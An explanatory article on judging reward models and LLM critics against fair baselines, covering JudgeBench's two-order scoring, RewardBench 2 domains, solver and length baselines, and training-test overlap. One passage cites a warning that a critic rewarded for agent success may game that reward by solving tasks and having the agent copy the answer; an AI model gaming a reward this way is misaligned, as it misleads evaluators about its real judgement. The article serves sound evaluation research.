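# Fair baselines for judging reward models and critics in isolation

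## What a critic is compared with, and why the choice matters

A generator is a model that produces outputs, and a critic is any model that assesses them, whether by a score, a verdict such as "incorrect", or a written comment. A reward model is a critic trained to score responses, usually those of a large language model. The scores are used to rank the responses or to train the generator.

The best-known use of critics is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare responses, a reward model learns from their comparisons, and the developer then trains a language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Developers also use critics to filter training data, to pick one of several answers before a user sees any, and to advise agents, which are language models that work through a task in steps by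 calling tools.

Nearly every critic is a language model with some training or a prompt added, which makes the critic's own contribution hard to measure. A good result may come from the base model, its size, a careful prompt, extra computation, or easy test material. The usual remedy is to run the same test with a baseline in the critic's place and credit the critic only with the difference. The meaning of that difference depends on which baseline was used.

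### Reward models and prompted critics

The standard reward model is scalar, meaning that it outputs a single number. A developer takes a language model and adds a small linear layer, which turns the model's internal state at the end of the text into a score. The training data are preference pairs: one prompt, two responses, and a record of which response a person (or an automated check) chose. To connect scores with choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. For a prompt *x*, two responses *y*₁ and *y*₂, and a score *r*, the probability that a judge prefers the first response is

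$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Training adjusts the network so that this formula gives high probability to the choices in the data. Equal scores mean a probability of 50%, a lead of one point means about 73%, and a lead of three points means about 95%. Adding ten to every score does not change these probabilities, because the formula uses only the difference between scores. Training compares only responses to the same prompt, so a score of 4 on one prompt and 2 on another does not show that the first response is better. A fair test of a scalar reward model normally has it rank several responses to one prompt. A test that applies one cut-off score across all prompts puts the model at a disadvantage that has little to do with its ability to rank.

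A generative reward model writes a judgement in ordinary language before giving its score or verdict. It needs more computation per response than a scalar model, but a person can read its stated reasons, though those reasons may not have produced the verdict.

A prompted critic is a general-purpose language model that has been prompted, but not trained, to assess outputs. Lambert reprints an early prompt of this kind from MT-Bench, a test of chat models. It contains a user's question and two answers, a list of qualities to consider (including accuracy, depth and relevance), a warning against favouring the longer answer or the one that comes first, and an instruction to give a short explanation before a verdict in a fixed format. A prompt like this can supply a good deal of the critic's judging skill, which is one reason a weak prompt makes a weak baseline.

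Authors disagree on terminology. Lambert treats "generative reward modeling" and "LLM-as-a-judge" as the same topic. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) separates them and reserves "LLM-as-a-judge" for off-the-shelf models without task-specific training. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) calls both reward models and prompted judges "verifiers". For a fair comparison, the important distinction is between reward models, which are trained to assess, and prompted critics, which are not, because developers usually want credit for that training.

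Critics also differ in how much of a response they score at once. An outcome reward model learns from whether the final answer was right, while a process reward model learns from labels on the individual steps, typically "correct", "neutral" or "incorrect". A solution that reaches the right number through a faulty step therefore gets a good outcome label but a bad label for that step. To rank whole solutions, a process reward model needs a rule for combining its step scores. The rule can decide the ranking, so comparing two process reward models under different rules is partly a comparison of the rules. For example, a solution with step scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 ranks above one with 0.7 on all four steps if the rule is to average the scores (0.75 to 0.70), but below it if the rule is to use the lowest score (0.3 to 0.7).

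"Critic" and "baseline" also have unrelated meanings in reinforcement learning, and the same papers often use both senses. In reinforcement learning, a critic is a value function, a network that estimates from a partly finished output how much reward is still to come. Its targets shift as the model being trained changes. A baseline is a quantity that the training algorithm subtracts from the reward to make the updates less noisy, such as the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. A paper can therefore remove the critic and change the baseline without comparing any two judges.

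### Testing a critic in isolation

Testing a critic in isolation means running it on fixed inputs, apart from the system it will later train or steer. The tester collects the generator's outputs beforehand and gives every critic the same ones, so differences in the outputs cannot explain why one critic does better than another. In the simplest version, each output has a label, and the tester counts how often the critic's assessment agrees with it.

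In another version, the critic chooses among outputs. The tester samples several outputs for each task, and every critic being compared must pick from this same fixed set, called the candidate pool. People confuse two measures used with this version. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled outputs is correct. It depends on the generator, the tasks and the number of samples, but not on the critic. Best-of-k accuracy, the probability that the one output a critic picks from k is correct, also depends on the critic's skill and can't exceed pass@k. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (Tomihari and Ichikawa, 2026) points out that even a perfect selector fails on a task if every candidate is wrong.

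Critics have to be compared on the same pool of candidates. If nine in ten candidates are correct on every task, a critic that picks at random will be right 90% of the time. A far better critic with a poor pool may be right only 50% of the time, so a table that compares the two figures mostly ranks the generators that produced the candidates.

Testing a critic in isolation, on fixed inputs, misses some effects that matter in use. An agent that receives a comment halfway through a task acts differently from then on. A generator in training moves towards whatever the critic scores highly, including outputs it overrates. An isolated test can therefore rank critics reliably and still fail to predict which one will be most useful inside a larger system.

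### One result and its rival explanations

Suppose a lab fine-tunes a critic with 8 billion parameters to comment on a coding agent's work. The agent solves 400 of 1,000 test tasks alone and 520 with the critic. The lab concludes that its training produced a skilled critic.

With 1,000 tasks, a gap of 120 is too large to be due to chance, so the comparison is useful to anyone choosing between the original agent and the agent with the critic. The lab's conclusion is a stronger claim, and the two runs differ in more than the critic's training. One run includes an additional model, with its own knowledge and running cost. At least five other explanations fit the same numbers.

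One explanation is that the base model could already judge. Fine-tuning starts from a capable general model, which may well spot an agent's mistakes without further training. To test this, the lab can compare the critic with its untrained counterpart, the same base model prompted to do the same task. If the agent solves 510 tasks with the untrained counterpart, the lab's training accounts for ten of the 120 extra tasks. If it solves 405, training accounts for nearly all of them.

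Many developers do include a prompted critic, but the result depends on which one they choose. Suppose the lab adds a model with 3 billion parameters and a one-line prompt, and the agent completes 430 tasks. The trained critic now leads by 90 tasks, but some of that lead may come from differences in model size or prompt quality rather than from training. To rule this out, the lab needs a prompted critic at least as large as its trained one, with a prompt that has been improved on practice tasks outside the test. It is fair to require this work on the prompt because fine-tuning has shown the trained critic many examples of what counts as a mistake and how to report it, while the prompted critic has only its instructions.

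A much larger prompted model is also worth adding, to test whether a specialised critic is needed at all. If the lab's critic loses to a model fifty times its size, its training may still have worked, and the smaller critic may still be better value.

Each comment from a critic also gives the agent another chance to review its work, and the agent might also improve if it got the same number of chances from a fixed message ("check your last step"). The fair comparison is therefore with the agent alone, given an equal budget to spend on more attempts or longer work. For tasks with short final answers, a strong version of this baseline that needs little compute is majority vote, which samples several answers and returns the most frequent one. The budget has to include the text the critic reads as well as the text it writes, because a critic that rereads the whole record of the agent's work every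 few steps can process far more text than the agent produces. If the lab counts a task as solved when either the first or the revised attempt passes, it has measured pass@2, and a critic with nothing useful to offer would appear to help.

The critic may also have had the answer. The answer can leak into its input through a reference solution, a correctness label or the results of hidden tests. Only inspecting the inputs can rule that out, and Tomihari and Ichikawa guard against it by withholding all three until the system has fixed its final answer. Even without a leak, a critic that can solve the task may put the solution in its comment for the agent to copy. Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026), in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, warn that on short tasks that need no tools, a critic rewarded in training whenever the agent succeeds may do best by solving the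 task and having the agent repeat the solution.

For that case the lab needs a solver baseline, which is the accuracy of the critic's underlying model when it answers the tasks itself. This accuracy is more informative on the tasks that the agent solves only with the critic's help than it is overall. If the critic's model can solve most of those tasks alone, the critic's comments may have contained solutions. If it can solve hardly any, that is much less likely, and the critic has probably contributed something closer to judgement. The difference may not matter to users, but it matters to anyone who hopes that the critic will help with tasks too hard for it to solve.

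The remaining explanation is that the test resembled the critic's training data. The tasks might come from the same software projects, or the outputs from the same agent, so that the critic has learnt that agent's habits and would misjudge another's outputs. Comparing the critic with an untrained counterpart on the same test does not control for this, because only the critic was trained on similar data. The lab has to repeat the comparison on tasks from a new source, with outputs from other agents, and see how much of the critic's lead remains.

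Tests can also overlap with each other. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) note in *REWARDBENCH 2* that most earlier tests of reward models took their prompts from tests that developers also run on finished language models. A reward model's score on such a test may then predict a language model's later results partly because the prompts are the same. For their own test, they drew most of the prompts from unreleased human queries and checked them for overlap with twenty widely used tests.

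If the lab can do only one more run, it should put the critic's untrained counterpart into the same loop, with the same agent, tasks and schedule of comments. That run holds size constant and gives the agent as many occasions to revise, so it helps test several of the rival explanations at once. The two runs may still use different numbers of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), for example if training has taught the critic to write comments three times as long, so the lab should count the tokens in both. The comparison also doesn't show whether training improved the critic's judgement or its ability to solve the tasks.

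## Accuracy on labelled responses: trained reward models against prompted models

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released *RewardBench* in 2024 as the first benchmark for reward models. It uses the simplest isolated test, accuracy on labelled responses. Each item has a prompt, a "chosen" response and a "rejected" one. The reward model scores both responses, and its accuracy is the share of items where it scores the chosen one higher.

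Tests like this run quickly. Malik and colleagues put the running time of RewardBench 2, the successor to RewardBench, at about eight minutes for a reward model with 8 billion parameters. Trained reward models and prompted critics can read the same items, but testers often ask them different questions about those items and score their answers by different rules, which complicates the comparison.

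### How JudgeBench gets its labels

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) argue in *JudgeBench* that crowd workers cannot reliably label responses to hard questions, because workers may favour whichever answer sounds more plausible or is longer. The team therefore used questions with checkable answers, drawn from college-level exams, logic puzzles, competition maths and programming contests. For each question they sampled several responses from GPT-4o, graded them, and discarded the question if all were right or all were wrong. They then paired one right response with one wrong response for each remaining question. The automatic grader sometimes marked a correct solution wrong because of its formatting, so they also had GPT-4o-mini grade the responses and dropped those on which the two graders disagreed.

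The resulting 350 pairs cover general knowledge (154), reasoning (98), maths (56) and coding (42). GPT-4o wrote both responses in every pair, so a critic gains nothing by recognising the stronger author, and the responses differ little in style. The drawback is that pairs are especially hard to judge for the model that wrote them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 64.3% on this set but 44.8% on a second set that it wrote itself.

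### One base model and three scores

The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose model from Meta, seem to show clearly how much training adds. The model scores 40.86% as a prompted critic. Skywork built two trained critics on it. One, which reads both responses and writes a verdict, scores 53.43%, and the other, a scalar reward model, scores 62.29%. Tan and colleagues describe the scalar model's 21-point gain over the base model as huge, and infer that a specialised critic built from a weak model can judge a stronger model.

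These scores are not directly comparable. A critic that reads two responses at once may favour whichever comes first, so Tan and colleagues run it twice on each pair, swapping the order. A pair counts as an error if the two verdicts contradict each other or are both ties, and as correct if one verdict is right and the other is a tie. A scalar reward model scores each response separately, so order cannot make it contradict itself.

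*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) calls the two-order rule "consistent accuracy" and writes it as

$$Acc = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat V(x)=V^*(x) \,\wedge\, \hat V(\bar x)=V^*(\bar x)\right]$$

where *P* is the set of pairs, *x* is a pair in one order and *x̄* the same pair in the other, *V̂* is the critic's verdict and *V\** the right one. The bracket is worth 1 if both verdicts are right and 0 otherwise.

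The rule changes the score expected from guessing. A critic that tosses a coin for every verdict is right in both orders 25% of the time, while a scalar model that assigns random scores wins 50% of pairs. A critic that always picks the first response gets 0%, and one whose preferences are consistent across orders but unrelated to correctness gets 50%. In general, a critic with no skill that contradicts itself on a share *s* of pairs scores (1 − *s*)/2. If the prompt allows ties, a critic that guesses at random between the three verdicts gets 33%.

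Tan and colleagues use 50% as the random baseline throughout, which makes their pairwise critics look worse than they are. Random guessing would score 25%, because a critic must get both of its verdicts on a pair right. They conclude that GPT-4o with a bare prompt does no better than guessing because it scores 50.86%, but if it contradicted itself on a fifth of the pairs, about 61% of its individual verdicts would be right. They also place most of the trained critics well below random, though nearly all of those score above 25%.

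### Putting the scores on one scale

The fix is simple arithmetic, though it needs one more number. Leave ties aside, and let *c* be the share of pairs that the critic gets right in both orders. Every contradictory pair contains exactly one right verdict, so the share of single verdicts that are right, or per-call accuracy, is

$$\text{per-call accuracy} = c + \frac{s}{2}$$

A model that guesses gets 50% on this measure no matter how it guesses, and so does a scalar model that assigns random scores. The last column below is calculated from published figures, and Tan and colleagues do not report it.

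| Critic | Published score | Contradictory pairs | Per-call accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, prompted | 40.86% | not reported | 40.9% to 70.4% |
| Skywork 8B, trained to write verdicts | 53.43% | 18.86% | 62.9% |
| Skywork 8B, scalar reward model | 62.29% | none possible | 62.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, prompted | 52.29% | not reported | 52.3% to 76.1% |
| Skywork 70B, trained to write verdicts | 57.43% | 18.29% | 66.6% |

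Tan and colleagues report contradiction rates for the trained pairwise critics. The formula is exact for the two from Skywork because they never declared a tie or produced an unreadable verdict. Applying it removes the scalar model's nine-point lead over the 8B verdict-writer, which now leads by two pairs out of 350. The 70B verdict-writer now scores higher than all five scalar models that Tan and colleagues tested, the best of which scores 64.29%, although with 350 pairs the standard error on each figure is about 2.5 points.

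The effect of training on the 8B model is still unclear because the prompted version's contradiction rate is missing. If the prompted model never contradicted itself, the scalar model leads by the full 21 points. If every pair the prompted model failed was a contradiction, the prompted model leads by eight points. The first case is implausible because it would put the prompted model's per-call accuracy below 50%, meaning that it picks the wrong answer more often than the right one. Excluding that possibility leaves the prompted model's accuracy between 50% and 70%, with the scalar model's 62.3% near the middle of that range.

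Small prompted models can have extreme position bias. Tan and colleagues also ran Mistral-7B, an older model of similar size, with a bare prompt. It picked the first response in 624 of 700 calls and scored 7.43%. If it picked the second response in the other 76 calls, its per-call accuracy was between 47% and 54%, about the same as guessing. Its position bias makes the published score much lower.

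For a new test, the tester can run every pair in both orders and average the two results, which gives the critic half credit when its two verdicts contradict each other. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) does this for generative models and reports the averages beside the accuracy of scalar models. Alternatively, the prompted critic can rate each response alone, so that order cannot affect the ratings, but coarse ratings then produce many ties. A developer that uses a different procedure should at least say so. For example, *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) warns that its critic's pairwise scores on RM-Bench, another labelled test, are not directly comparable with those of scalar models.

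Not all contradictions are due to order. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) repeatedly gave two critics identical inputs, at a sampling setting that allows variation, and about 14% of verdicts flipped. Measuring order bias itself therefore requires repeating the same order as well as swapping it. Tan and colleagues ran most of their critics at the setting with the least randomness, so random flips probably affect their figures less.

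The two-order rule also penalizes some critics more than others. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how often 16 prompted critics changed their verdict when the order of the responses changed, on the chat test MT-Bench and on JudgeBench. Most changed it more often on JudgeBench, three of them at least 2.4 times as often, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed it less often. The difference in score between a weak and a strong critic under this rule therefore partly reflects how consistent each one is when the order changes.

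One comparison holds without any rescoring. In results that Tan and colleagues added in early 2025, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scores 80.86% as a prompted critic at its highest effort setting, and DeepSeek-R1 scores 73.14%. Both beat the best scalar model's 64.29% even though they were scored under the stricter rule, and their per-call accuracy can only be higher. They are expensive to run because they write long chains of reasoning for each verdict, but on these pairs they were clearly more accurate than the reward models of the time.

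### Judging compared with solving

JudgeBench is also well suited to measuring the solver baseline, because every pair comes from a question with a known answer. Tan and colleagues had four models answer the questions directly and compared the results with the same models' scores as critics.

| Model | Solves, overall | Judges, overall | Solves / judges, maths | Solves / judges, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
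| GPT-4o | 54.57% | 56.57% | 58.93 / 75.00 | 73.81 / 59.52 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.57% | 64.29% | 60.71 / 66.07 | 88.10 / 64.29 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 57.71% | 56.86% | 63.27 / 69.64 | 66.67 / 50.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.29% | 47.14% | 37.50 / 64.29 | 64.29 / 26.19 |

Overall, the models judge about as well as they solve, and Tan and colleagues conclude that the two abilities are highly correlated. The match is less informative than it looks, because their judging prompt has the critic write its own answer first and then compare the responses with it, so judging includes solving the question. GPT-4o's solving rate is also near the middle partly because the test keeps only questions that GPT-4o sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

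Suppose a critic relies only on solving: it answers the question, picks the response that agrees with its answer, and tosses a coin in each order when neither agrees. At GPT-4o's solving rate, it would answer correctly, and so judge correctly, on 54.57% of pairs. If its wrong answers always matched the wrong response, it would get none of the other pairs right and its total would stay at 54.57%. If they never did, it would get a quarter of the other pairs right, because both coin tosses must be right, and its total would be 65.9%. GPT-4o's actual score as a critic, 56.57%, is near the bottom of that range, so there is no sign of judging skill beyond solving.

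Results by subject differ from the overall result. In maths, all four models judge better than they solve, presumably because a faulty step is easier to notice than to avoid. In coding, they all judge much worse than they solve. A program has no short final answer to compare, so a model that could write a working program may still struggle to tell which of two long ones fails. Scalar reward models also struggle with coding. Four of the five that Tan and colleagues tested score exactly 50%, which for them is chance, although the test has only 42 coding pairs.

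Similar arithmetic weakens the claim that a weak model can be trained to judge a stronger one. A scalar model that recognised the right answer on a quarter of the questions and guessed on the rest would score about 62%, which is what Skywork's 8B reward model scored. Tan and colleagues don't report how many of the questions its base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, can solve. If it could solve a quarter of them, the reward model could have reached its score without any ability the base model lacked.

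### RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2 is broader and has four responses per prompt, one of which is correct. Random guessing therefore scores 25%, both for a scalar model that ranks the responses and for a prompted critic that picks from all four at once.

The 1,865 items fall into six domains, and Malik and colleagues labelled each domain differently. For precise instruction following, short programs check whether a response obeys a constraint such as avoiding the letter "u". For maths, a majority vote among sampled answers selects the right one, and a person verifies it. Each Focus item contains three off-topic responses, which the generators produced from slightly altered versions of the prompt. Each safety item has one response that properly declines a request and three that comply. For factuality, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to agree on the most accurate response. The sixth domain, Ties,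 has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", and is scored differently. The model has to rank all the right answers above all the wrong ones, and gets further credit if the gap between right and wrong is wider than the spread among the right ones.

The final score is an unweighted average over the six domains, so the 160 instruction-following items together count as much as the 495 focus items. The table shows part of the leaderboard from mid-2025.

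| Model | Type | Average | Factuality | Instructions | Maths | Safety | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | prompted | 77.2 | 65.7 | 55.3 | 81.1 | 90.9 | 86.7 | 83.4 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | trained | 76.7 | 78.5 | 37.2 | 69.9 | 95.8 | 95.4 | 83.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | prompted | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 |
| Ai2 reward model, Llama 3.1 8B | trained | 72.8 | 74.3 | 44.4 | 61.7 | 89.6 | 90.7 | 76.4 |
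| GPT-4.1 | prompted | 72.3 | 82.9 | 39.7 | 65.2 | 87.3 | 73.4 | 85.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | prompted | 67.7 | 65.3 | 46.9 | 53.4 | 88.1 | 83.1 | 69.7 |

At the top of the ranking, a prompted model and a trained one are half a point apart. Further down, an 8B reward model scores slightly higher than GPT-4.1, but its lead comes entirely from the Focus domain, where it is 17 points ahead. Averaged over the other five domains, GPT-4.1 leads by 72.1 to 69.3. Whether the small reward model is better depends on how much the user cares about spotting off-topic responses.

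The trained models in the table do best on Focus and Safety, but Gemini 2.5 Flash is far ahead of them on maths and instructions. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) finds a similar split on long responses. Scalar models lead overall, but most of them reach only about 70% on maths, against over 90% for generative models. A single average hides this split, so a developer who relies on it to choose a critic for maths could easily pick the wrong type.

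Malik and colleagues tried two prompts on each prompted model and kept the better result, to give these models their best chance, since there is no settled way to prompt a critic. One prompt shows all four responses and asks for the best. The other asks for a rating from 1 to 10 for each response alone, and a two-way tie for first place earns half a point. Keeping the better result means choosing the prompt on the test items. Ai2's own reward models had a similar advantage, because the 8B figure is the best of several training runs that differed in settings and random seed. It would be cleaner to choose both the prompt and the training run on separate items.

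The prompted scores may still be too low. Some safety requests may have triggered the content filters of commercial models, which would lower their scores for reasons that have little to do with judgement. Gemini 2.5 Pro also scores almost ten points below the smaller Flash model, which is hard to explain by ability alone. In the factuality domain, Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the labelled answer on every item that survived its own check during construction, yet it scores only 73.3% on the finished domain. The wording and format of the question seem to account for a good part of that drop, so a prompted model's score on this leaderboard depends on the prompt as well as the model.

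### Scores from 2026

Newer results exist for both tests, but they come from different versions. On JudgeBench, *RTLC* (Morandi, 2026) reports 64.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a plain prompt and 78.6% with a staged one. The paper describes one verdict per pair, so random guessing would score 50%, and neither figure should be compared directly with the two-order scores. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results from papers, lists Qwen3.5-35B at 87.38% on a version that merges the pairs written by GPT-4o with those written by Claude. This figure is second-hand, and readers should check which rule produced it before relying on it.

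*Reliability without Validity* ranks models on JudgeBench, MT-Bench and the first RewardBench. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are in the top three on all of them. Llama 3.3 70B is fifth on MT-Bench but nineteenth on JudgeBench, so the choice of benchmark can decide whether a prompted baseline looks strong or weak.

In January 2026, Wizwand's *Reward Modeling on RewardBench 2 (test)* ranked CE-RM-4B, a trained 4B critic, first with 76.3, just ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash with 75.9. Both rate one response at a time. CE-RM-4B is a new reward model, while Gemini 2.5 Flash is a prompted model from the spring of 2025, so the result is weak evidence of how trained critics compare with current general-purpose models.

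Other papers change the test. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the Ties domain, sets aside 100 items from each remaining domain for development, and averages three runs on the rest. *RM-OPD* (2026) splits each four-response item into three comparisons of the right answer with a wrong one, and counts the item as correct only if the critic picks the right answer in all three. A scalar model meets this rule whenever it scores the right answer highest, so random scores still get 25% of items right. A pairwise critic that guesses at random on each comparison gets only 12.5% right, so the two kinds of critic have different chance accuracies under the same rule, as they do on JudgeBench.

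Releasing item-level results would settle many of these questions, because anyone could then apply the same rule to every model. Stanford's AIMS Lab has published such results for 188 models on the benchmark by Malik and colleagues and for 118 models on the original RewardBench. The lab's *RewardBench* page marks the original as saturated, but the lab does not consider the benchmark by Malik and colleagues saturated. Item-level results also let a tester compare two critics on only the items where they disagree, which is a more sensitive test than comparing their averages.

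### Baselines that need no judgement

Chance is a weak baseline because a labelled test can contain cues that give away the answer, and a critic that has learnt them will beat chance without assessing the responses. Two simple baselines can expose this.

One baseline uses only length. The tester decides on separate items whether to pick the longest or the shortest response, then applies that rule to every test item and reports the accuracy. Tan and colleagues give only averages: right responses in JudgeBench contain 562.29 tokens on average and wrong ones 561.16. They take this as evidence that the benchmark effectively mitigates length bias. The averages give some support for that but don't prove it. If the right response were slightly longer in 70% of pairs and much shorter in the other 30%, the averages could be equal and picking the longer response would still score 70%. Counting the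 pairs in which the longer response is right would measure this directly and take a few seconds.

In the other baseline, the tester gives the critic the responses without the question and scores it as usual. Training a small model on responses without their questions is also worthwhile, because it can learn cues that an existing critic may not use. Neither JudgeBench nor RewardBench 2 comes with a published result for length alone or for responses alone, so it's hard to say how accurate a critic could be on either test using only such cues.

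In Malik and colleagues' Safety domain, the right response declines the request and the three wrong ones comply. A program that searched for refusal phrases might therefore do very well without reading the request, and some of the scores above 90% could reflect little more than a bias toward refusals. A fair safety test would need an equal number of items on which complying is right. In the Factuality domain, many of the wrong responses came from models instructed to make subtle errors, and Malik and colleagues found that reward models caught these errors more easily than natural ones. Planted errors may leave traces in the text that a critic can learn to detect.

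In Focus and instruction following, the right answer depends on what the prompt asked for, so a critic that cannot see the prompt should score about 25%. A much higher score would point to a flaw in the items. In maths, a good score without the question is harder to interpret. Solutions often restate the problem, and an arithmetic slip is visible in the response itself, so the critic may actually be checking the work.

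### Test pairs that resemble the training data

When a critic's training data resembles the test, the critic has an advantage that no prompted model gets. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) provide the standard evidence in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*. They tested four trained critics on each other's test sets, which came from the critics' own developers, and tested GPT-4 on the same sets. They also trained DeBERTa, a classifier about a twentieth the size of a 7B model, on each critic's data.

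| Critic, on its own test set | Measure | Trained critic | DeBERTa, same data | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | accuracy | 82.4% | 81.3% | 84.2% |
| PandaLM-7B | accuracy | 69.0% | 72.3% | 75.8% |
| Auto-J-13B | agreement | 53.6% | 31.7% | 56.9% |
| Prometheus-13B | correlation | 0.864 | 0.835 | 0.742 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that trained critics match or even surpass GPT-4 on their own tests but do worse than GPT-4 elsewhere. The claim about the critics' own tests is a little generous, since only Prometheus clearly beats GPT-4 on its own test. GPT-4 wrote the labels for that test, so Prometheus has learnt to predict GPT-4's scores more accurately than GPT-4 reproduces them when prompted later. The other three critics come close to GPT-4 on their own tests but don't beat it on accuracy or agreement.

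The DeBERTa column better shows what a trained critic has learnt. DeBERTa, a small classifier, does nearly as well as the developers' trained language model, or better, on three of the four tests. A model can therefore score highly on a developer's own test with little of what a large language model knows. Huang and colleagues suggest that DeBERTa fails on the fourth test, Auto-J's, because many of the texts are too long for it. A small classifier trained on the same data is a good baseline for any new critic, and training it takes very little compute.

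The trained critics do much worse on out-of-domain tests. On MT-Bench they score between 48.7% and 55.2%, while GPT-4 scores 66.9%. The gap is widest on LLMBar, whose adversarial pairs contain a correct response and a wrong one that looks more polished. The four critics score between 17% and 47% on those pairs, while GPT-4 scores between 64% and 77%. Huang and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards surface quality. Scores so far below 50% fit that interpretation, though any ties that a critic declares would also lower its score.

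Part of the drop comes from the question format. Prometheus was trained to grade one response at a time. It scored 24.6% on JudgeLM's test when asked to pick the better of two responses, but 54.2% when Huang and colleagues had it grade each response separately and compared the grades. A fair test of how well a critic generalises has to let it answer in the format it was trained on, because otherwise its score will reflect both poor judgement and an unfamiliar format.

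Training data can even contain the test pairs themselves. The maths part of the original RewardBench draws on PRM800K, a public collection of labelled solutions widely used to train reward models. Tan and colleagues suspect this is why the best models score up to 97% on the reasoning part of RewardBench, while top reward models score only 64% on JudgeBench, although JudgeBench is also harder by design. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) adds that the original RewardBench favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the old and new versions of RewardBench agree less for other developers' models than for models they trained themselves. They read this as a possible sign that developers had tuned to the old test.

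The usual check for overlap compares prompts, and it needs to compare them with the reward model's training data. Malik and colleagues screened their prompts against tests of finished language models, which does not show whether a given reward model trained on the same prompts or responses. They also used unreleased prompts, which helped at the time, but a reward model trained after the release could have seen all of them.

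Prompted models can also be contaminated, though less directly. If a general-purpose model has seen the exam questions behind JudgeBench with their answers, it can judge the pairs from memory. This would also raise its solving rate, so the solver baseline can partly reveal the problem. For a trained critic with private training data, the practical option is to repeat the comparison on new pairs, made the same way from questions that appeared after its training ended.

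## What "the same prompt" means, and how strong the prompted critic should be

A developer who reports that a trained critic and a prompted critic "used the same prompt" may mean any of three things, and the comparison measures something different in each case.

In the narrowest sense, "the same prompt" means that both models receive identical text and must reply in the same format. This comparison shows what would happen if someone swapped one model for the other in an existing system and changed nothing else. It is often unfair to the untrained model, because the trained critic may have been trained on that exact text. The bias reverses when the text is new to the trained critic. Prometheus more than doubled its score on another developer's test once Huang and colleagues let it grade one response at a time, as it had been trained to do.

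In a looser sense, "the same prompt" means that each model gets the same information (the question, responses, criteria and reference material) in a format it handles well. This comes closest to comparing judgement alone, but it's hard to decide what counts as information. A critic trained on 50,000 preference pairs has learnt what the annotators preferred, such as whether they liked long answers. A prompt that only asks for "the better response" leaves that out, although a sentence or a few worked examples could supply some of it.

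The third meaning is equal effort. The developer spends the same amount of work on each model's prompt, and the two prompts may end up quite different. This comparison shows which approach gives the better critic for a given amount of work. It can favour general-purpose models, which follow many kinds of instruction, whereas fine-tuned critics usually need one fixed procedure, as Liu, Shi and colleagues (2025) note in *REIFE*. If the developer sets no limit on prompt work, the prompted critic can keep improving while the trained one does not.

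Suppose a trained critic scores 75%. Its untrained counterpart scores 60% with the training text, 66% with the same criteria in a format it handles better, and 71% after a week of prompt tuning. The gain from training is 15, 9 or 4 points, depending on the prompt. An evaluation should use the 9-point gain to test whether training improved the model's judgement and the 4-point gain to test whether training was worth the effort.

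### What two papers held fixed

*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains critics to write a critique before their verdict, using a small number of human critiques. The paper applies this method and the competing ones to the same two base models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B. One baseline is the untrained model, "the backbone used directly as a GRM" (a generative reward model). Public reward models are listed "for reference only due to differences in training data and backbones". These choices hold the base model fixed. The trained critic always gives its most probable output, so random variation in its wording does not affect the result.

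Even when both critics use the same base model and format, the trained critic has an advantage because it practised the format as well as the judging. During training, a reply in an invalid format scored −1, a wrong verdict scored 0, and a right verdict scored at least 1. A tester can separate the two skills by reporting how many of the untrained model's replies the scoring program cannot read, and by asking for those replies again.

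Li and colleagues also ran Qwen3-4B in its non-thinking mode, without the long reasoning it can write before an answer. Keeping that setting for both models makes sense if the comparison requires identical conditions. If it requires equal effort instead, turning the reasoning on is one of the first things a developer would try with the untrained model, and the result would show how much of the training's benefit that setting could provide without training.

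Du, Zuo and colleagues (2026) provide a cleaner example in *CriticGen*. Their system writes a rubric, or list of scoring criteria, for each answer. They had people compare these rubrics with a fixed checklist for the same 240 questions and answers, so that "only the rubric text differs". They also kept the lengths similar: the rubrics averaged 8.4 criteria and the checklist had nine. The raters gave the tailored rubrics 3.97 out of 5 for relevance and the checklist 3.33. The gap was smaller for coverage of likely faults, at 4.24 to 4.03.

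A second CriticGen model applies the criteria. Du and colleagues compare its scores, and those of general-purpose models, with reference scores from GPT-5, which they kept only where two other strong models agreed. Every model scores the same answer on the same criterion, but the CriticGen model was also trained on about 1.18 million examples of GPT-5 applying such criteria. Its scores correlate with the reference scores at 0.952, compared with 0.921 for GPT-5 itself, although it is built on a 7B base. As with Prometheus and GPT-4, the smaller model has probably learnt how the scores were assigned and is not necessarily the better judge. Adding a few scored examples to each prompted model's instructions would give it some of the same information.

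### The same model under different prompts

Changing the prompt's wording raised GPT-4o's score on JudgeBench from 50.86% with a bare prompt to 56.57% with Tan and colleagues' prompt, which tells the model to answer the question first. The difference is 20 of the 350 pairs. Under JudgeBench's two-order rule, some of that gain may come from fewer contradictory verdicts rather than better judgement.

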